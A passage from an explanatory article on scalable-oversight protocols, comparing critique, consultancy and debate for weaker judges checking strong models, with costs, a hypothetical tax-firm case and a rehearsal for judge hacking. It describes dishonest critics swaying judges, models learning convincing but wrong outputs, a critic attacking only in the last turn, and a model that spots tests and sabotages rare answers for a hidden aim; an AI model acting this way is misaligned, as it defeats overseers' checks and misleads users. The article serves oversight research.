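D also limits how much an extra round can help. Rebuttals changed 3.7 per cent of the Qwen judge's verdicts, so they could have raised accuracy by at most 3.7 points, and only if every change had been a correction. A team can find this limit without labels by running the protocol with and without the extra round on the same answers and counting the verdicts that change. If the limit is too low to matter, the team can drop the round.

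Macro-F1 and balanced accuracy have no such simple formula for paired verdicts. Elasky and colleagues resampled the test questions with replacement 10,000 times and recalculated the difference each time. The standard deviation of those differences is the standard error. A test has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of about 2.8 standard errors.

Even a large test can contain few of the strong model's mistakes. If the model is right 90 per cent of the time, 400 questions include only about 40 wrong answers, and a 50 per cent acceptance rate on those would have a margin of error of about 15 percentage points. The team can add questions that the model gets wrong, as long as it reweights the results to match the model's normal error rate when estimating overall accuracy.

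### What the extra speeches cost

The table gives the estimated API charges per problem in Elasky and colleagues' three successful pairings. The charges exclude the cost of producing the solution, which every format needs.

| Task and strong model | Solution alone | With one critique | Full consultancy | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles, Opus 4.6 | $0.43 | $0.76 | $1.48 | $1.55 |
| Puzzles, Gemini 3.1 Pro | $0.06 | $0.13 | $0.22 | $0.49 |
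| Code, Qwen3.5-122B | $0.016 | $0.021 | $0.035 | $0.059 |

In all three pairings, a single critique was cheaper than full consultancy and gave more accurate verdicts. Full debate was about as accurate as a single critique but cost two to four times as much. A single critique is therefore a sensible protocol to try first, unless the unaided judge is good enough.

### A case from start to finish

In a hypothetical example, a tax firm has a strong model draft answers to clients' questions about sales tax. A cheaper model acts as the judge and decides whether to send each answer or refer the question to an accountant. Both models see the question and the tax rules, so the judge's disadvantage is in capability rather than information. The firm takes 600 old questions that senior accountants have settled, uses 200 for tuning and keeps 400 for the final test.

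The strong model answers 140 of the 200 tuning questions correctly. The unaided judge accepts 126 of those answers and 36 of the 60 wrong ones, a balanced accuracy of 65 per cent. A critic giving its own verdicts accepts 126 correct answers and 18 wrong ones, a balanced accuracy of 80 per cent. The critic's higher accuracy makes a critique worth trying, and the firm tests the other formats at the same time.

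| What the judge sees | Right answers accepted (of 140) | Wrong answers accepted (of 60) | Correct verdicts | Extra strong-model calls per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 126 | 36 | 75.0% | 0 |
| Answer and its defence | 133 | 42 | 75.5% | 1 |
| Answer and one critique | 125 | 21 | 82.0% | 1 |
| Answer and two critiques | 124 | 19 | 82.5% | 2 |
| One critique, then a rebuttal from each side | 126 | 22 | 82.0% | 3 |

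The defence makes the judge accept more answers without making it better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The second critique improves only one verdict in 200 and requires another call on every question, so the firm chooses one critique.

The firm then tells the critic to approve all 60 wrong answers, and the judge accepts 51 of them, compared with 36 without a critic. The chosen protocol therefore depends on the critic's honesty, so the firm decides to have accountants review a random sample of accepted answers every month.

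On the 400 untouched questions, the strong model is right 280 times. The judge is right 302 times unaided and 327 times with a critique. The critique corrects 40 of the judge's verdicts and makes 15 correct ones wrong, so accuracy rises by 6.25 percentage points, with a 95 per cent margin of error of about 3.6 points.

Tuning took 1,200 strong-model calls and 1,000 judge calls, the dishonest critic took 120 calls, and the final test took 1,600, a total of 3,920. For every 1,000 questions in use, the critique adds 1,000 strong-model calls and stops about 65 wrong answers from reaching clients, but it sends about 68 more questions to accountants.

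About 15 per cent of the accepted answers are still wrong. The firm lets the system reply only where a mistake would be cheap to correct. When the developer releases a new version of the strong model, repeating the basic measurements on the tuning questions takes 800 calls.

### Rehearsing for training

If the firm wants to train the strong model on these verdicts, it also needs to know what happens when the model learns to write what the judge favors. In 2026, researchers at Arcadia Alignment, a group studying scalable oversight, published a way to test this before training, using best-of-N sampling.

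For each question, a strong model writes 50 solutions, then 50 critiques of each solution. A version with rebuttals adds 20 replies to each critique. The judge reads every exchange, and the probability it gives to "yes, this is correct" becomes the score. For each solution, the researchers first calculate the average score it would get if the critic submitted the most damaging of m critiques. They then calculate which solution would win if the solver drew n solutions at random, with repeats, and kept the one with the highest value. In a pool of N solutions, the one with rank r, where N is the best, wins with probability

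(r/N)ⁿ − ((r − 1)/N)ⁿ.

With 50 solutions, the best-scoring one has a 2 per cent chance of being chosen at n = 1 and an 18 per cent chance at n = 10. Raising n imitates training, which also makes high-scoring solutions more common, and raising m imitates training the critic. Checking the chosen solutions against an answer key shows whether they become correct more often. If accuracy falls as the scores rise, the judge is vulnerable to hacking.

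The experiment used 28 questions that Claude Sonnet 4.6 found difficult, drawn from competitive programming, ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and proofs in Lean, a language in which software can check every step. Without a critic, selection made the chosen programs more convincing but less often correct, though it raised accuracy on puzzles by about 20 points. A critique reduced such hacking on programs and proofs. A rebuttal helped further on programs and puzzles but did harm on proofs. To test whether debate gained only from using more computation, the experiment also gave the solver the same number of extra tokens to think with. Debate still did better on programs and puzzles, but extra thinking did better on proofs.

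Choosing the most damaging critiques made no significant difference to accuracy. In a brief follow-up, averaging the judge's score over many ordinary critiques helped a lot, while choosing the most damaging ones added little except on programs with rebuttals. A team that can make extra model calls might therefore gain more from averaging several critiques than from making the critic more aggressive.

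Harsher selection can favour a critique that persuades the judge with a wrong number, as one published example shows. The problem asks how many steps a random walk needs, on average, to visit every point of a tree, starting from the centre. The proposer's formula was wrong. A weak critique tried the case with two arms of one point each and got 6, which matched the formula, and the proposer scored 0.59. A stronger critique got 4 for the same case, and the score fell to zero. The paper describes this as a successful counterexample, but the correct figure is 5, since the walk takes one step to reach an end and four more on average to reach the other. The formula does fail there, so the judge's verdict was still right.

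The rehearsal treats each question separately, so it can't show a model learning a trick on one question and using it on others. It also can't reveal a strategy that appears in none of the sampled drafts, such as agreeing at first and attacking in the last turn, which the critic learned in the earlier training experiment. The researchers say that success in rehearsal is necessary for success in training but doesn't guarantee it. Calling it necessary seems too strong, because training can also teach useful behaviour that no draft contained.

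The finding about critics is also tentative. The estimates grew noisier as selection became stricter, so the test could have missed a small benefit. The debaters also had no private reasoning, and critics sometimes raised and withdrew several false objections before finding a real one, which probably made the judge trust them less. This rehearsal is too weak a basis for leaving the critic untrained.

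The method takes about 52,500 strong-model calls per question with rebuttals and costs about $500. Without rebuttals, it takes 2,550 calls, or roughly $25 at the same price per call. A team could start with the cheaper version on a dozen questions and check whether accuracy falls.

### Signs of failure

| Sign | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The critic marks well, but its critique doesn't help the judge | The judge ignores objections or only summarises them | Have the judge test the strongest objection on a concrete case, or replace the judge |
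| The critic marks no better than the judge | The critic has nothing to add | Give the critic tools or more time to reason, try another developer's model, or drop the critique |
| A critique makes the judge reject more right answers | False objections | Let the critic agree, ask for evidence the judge can check, and limit the length |
| A defence makes the judge accept more wrong answers | Deference to the advocate | Drop the defence |
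| Swapping the order of the arguments changes the verdict | Position bias | Average both orders, or replace the judge |
| Extra rounds change many verdicts but not accuracy | Noise | Drop the extra rounds |
| Both strong models disagree with the label | A faulty label or a shared mistake | Ask an expert who hasn't read the debate |
| The winner's lead vanishes in the final test | Overfitting during tuning | Use the cheapest protocol that performs about as well |
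| In training, reward rises while accuracy on a labelled sample falls | Judge hacking | Stop, return to an earlier version of the model, and change the judge or add a critic |

Elasky and colleagues suggest asking judges for the strongest check and asking critics for objections that a judge can test, but they haven't tried either. A simpler prompt helped their Qwen judge but lowered the gpt-oss judge's score, so a team tuning a protocol should measure again after each change.

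### Objections to choosing by test

The procedure needs labels, which are scarcest where oversight matters most. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) notes that people, by definition, struggle to evaluate the tasks that need scalable oversight, so it is hard to verify that any method works on them. A stronger model could supply the labels, but the same paper warns that a model that isn't robustly aligned may have hidden biases or be exploitable by other models.

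Cotra's answer was to practise now, while experts can still mark the results. A reader replied that people already face this problem when a business owner who doesn't know the law hires a lawyer who doesn't know the business to write a contract. The reader argued that, despite centuries of practice with such arrangements, an owner who was also a legal expert would still get a much better contract. Cotra accepted that work which only looks good to people is a major danger, but thought attempts at sandwiching could lead to better methods. Bowman and colleagues' experiment doesn't settle the disagreement, because their participants saw the answers as they went along.

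Another reply is that a protocol chosen on checkable tasks may also work on tasks nobody can check. A critic that finds a bug in a program might also find the hidden assumption in a research plan. Elasky and colleagues call this a hypothesis and do not test it. There is some reason to doubt it, since rebuttals in the Arcadia rehearsal helped with programs and puzzles but not with proofs, even though all three are checkable. A team can test transfer on a small scale by tuning on two kinds of task and writing down which protocol it expects to win on a third before looking at that task's labels. If such predictions fail on labeled tasks, the team has little reason to rely on them for tasks without labels.

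Tuning can also overfit the test set. Suppose a team tests ten prompts on 200 questions, and each prompt's true accuracy is 75 per cent. If their errors are unrelated, the best will appear, on average, almost five points better than it is. The overestimate is smaller when the prompts fail on the same questions. The standard remedy is to choose a prompt using one set of questions and report its accuracy on another, used only once. A team that compares several protocols on the second set should also require stronger evidence for each. These precautions protect only against chance, not against a change in the questions clients ask.

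The hardest objection to answer is that average accuracy is weak evidence about a model determined to deceive. A model that sabotages one answer in 1,000 has a 67 per cent chance of sabotaging none in a 400-question test. If it can recognise the test, adding questions hardly helps, because it can hold off until the test is over.

A partial reply is to test the judge against deliberate deception, as the tax firm did with its critic. Bowman and colleagues argue that debate suits sandwiching because it requires even a normally helpful model to make the best case for a wrong answer. Researchers have run such tests only with models that were following instructions or training to win an argument. These tests don't show how a judge would fare against a model that waits to deceive until the one answer that matters to its own hidden aim. A team that takes that risk seriously also has to limit what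 a single accepted answer can do, however well the protocol scores.
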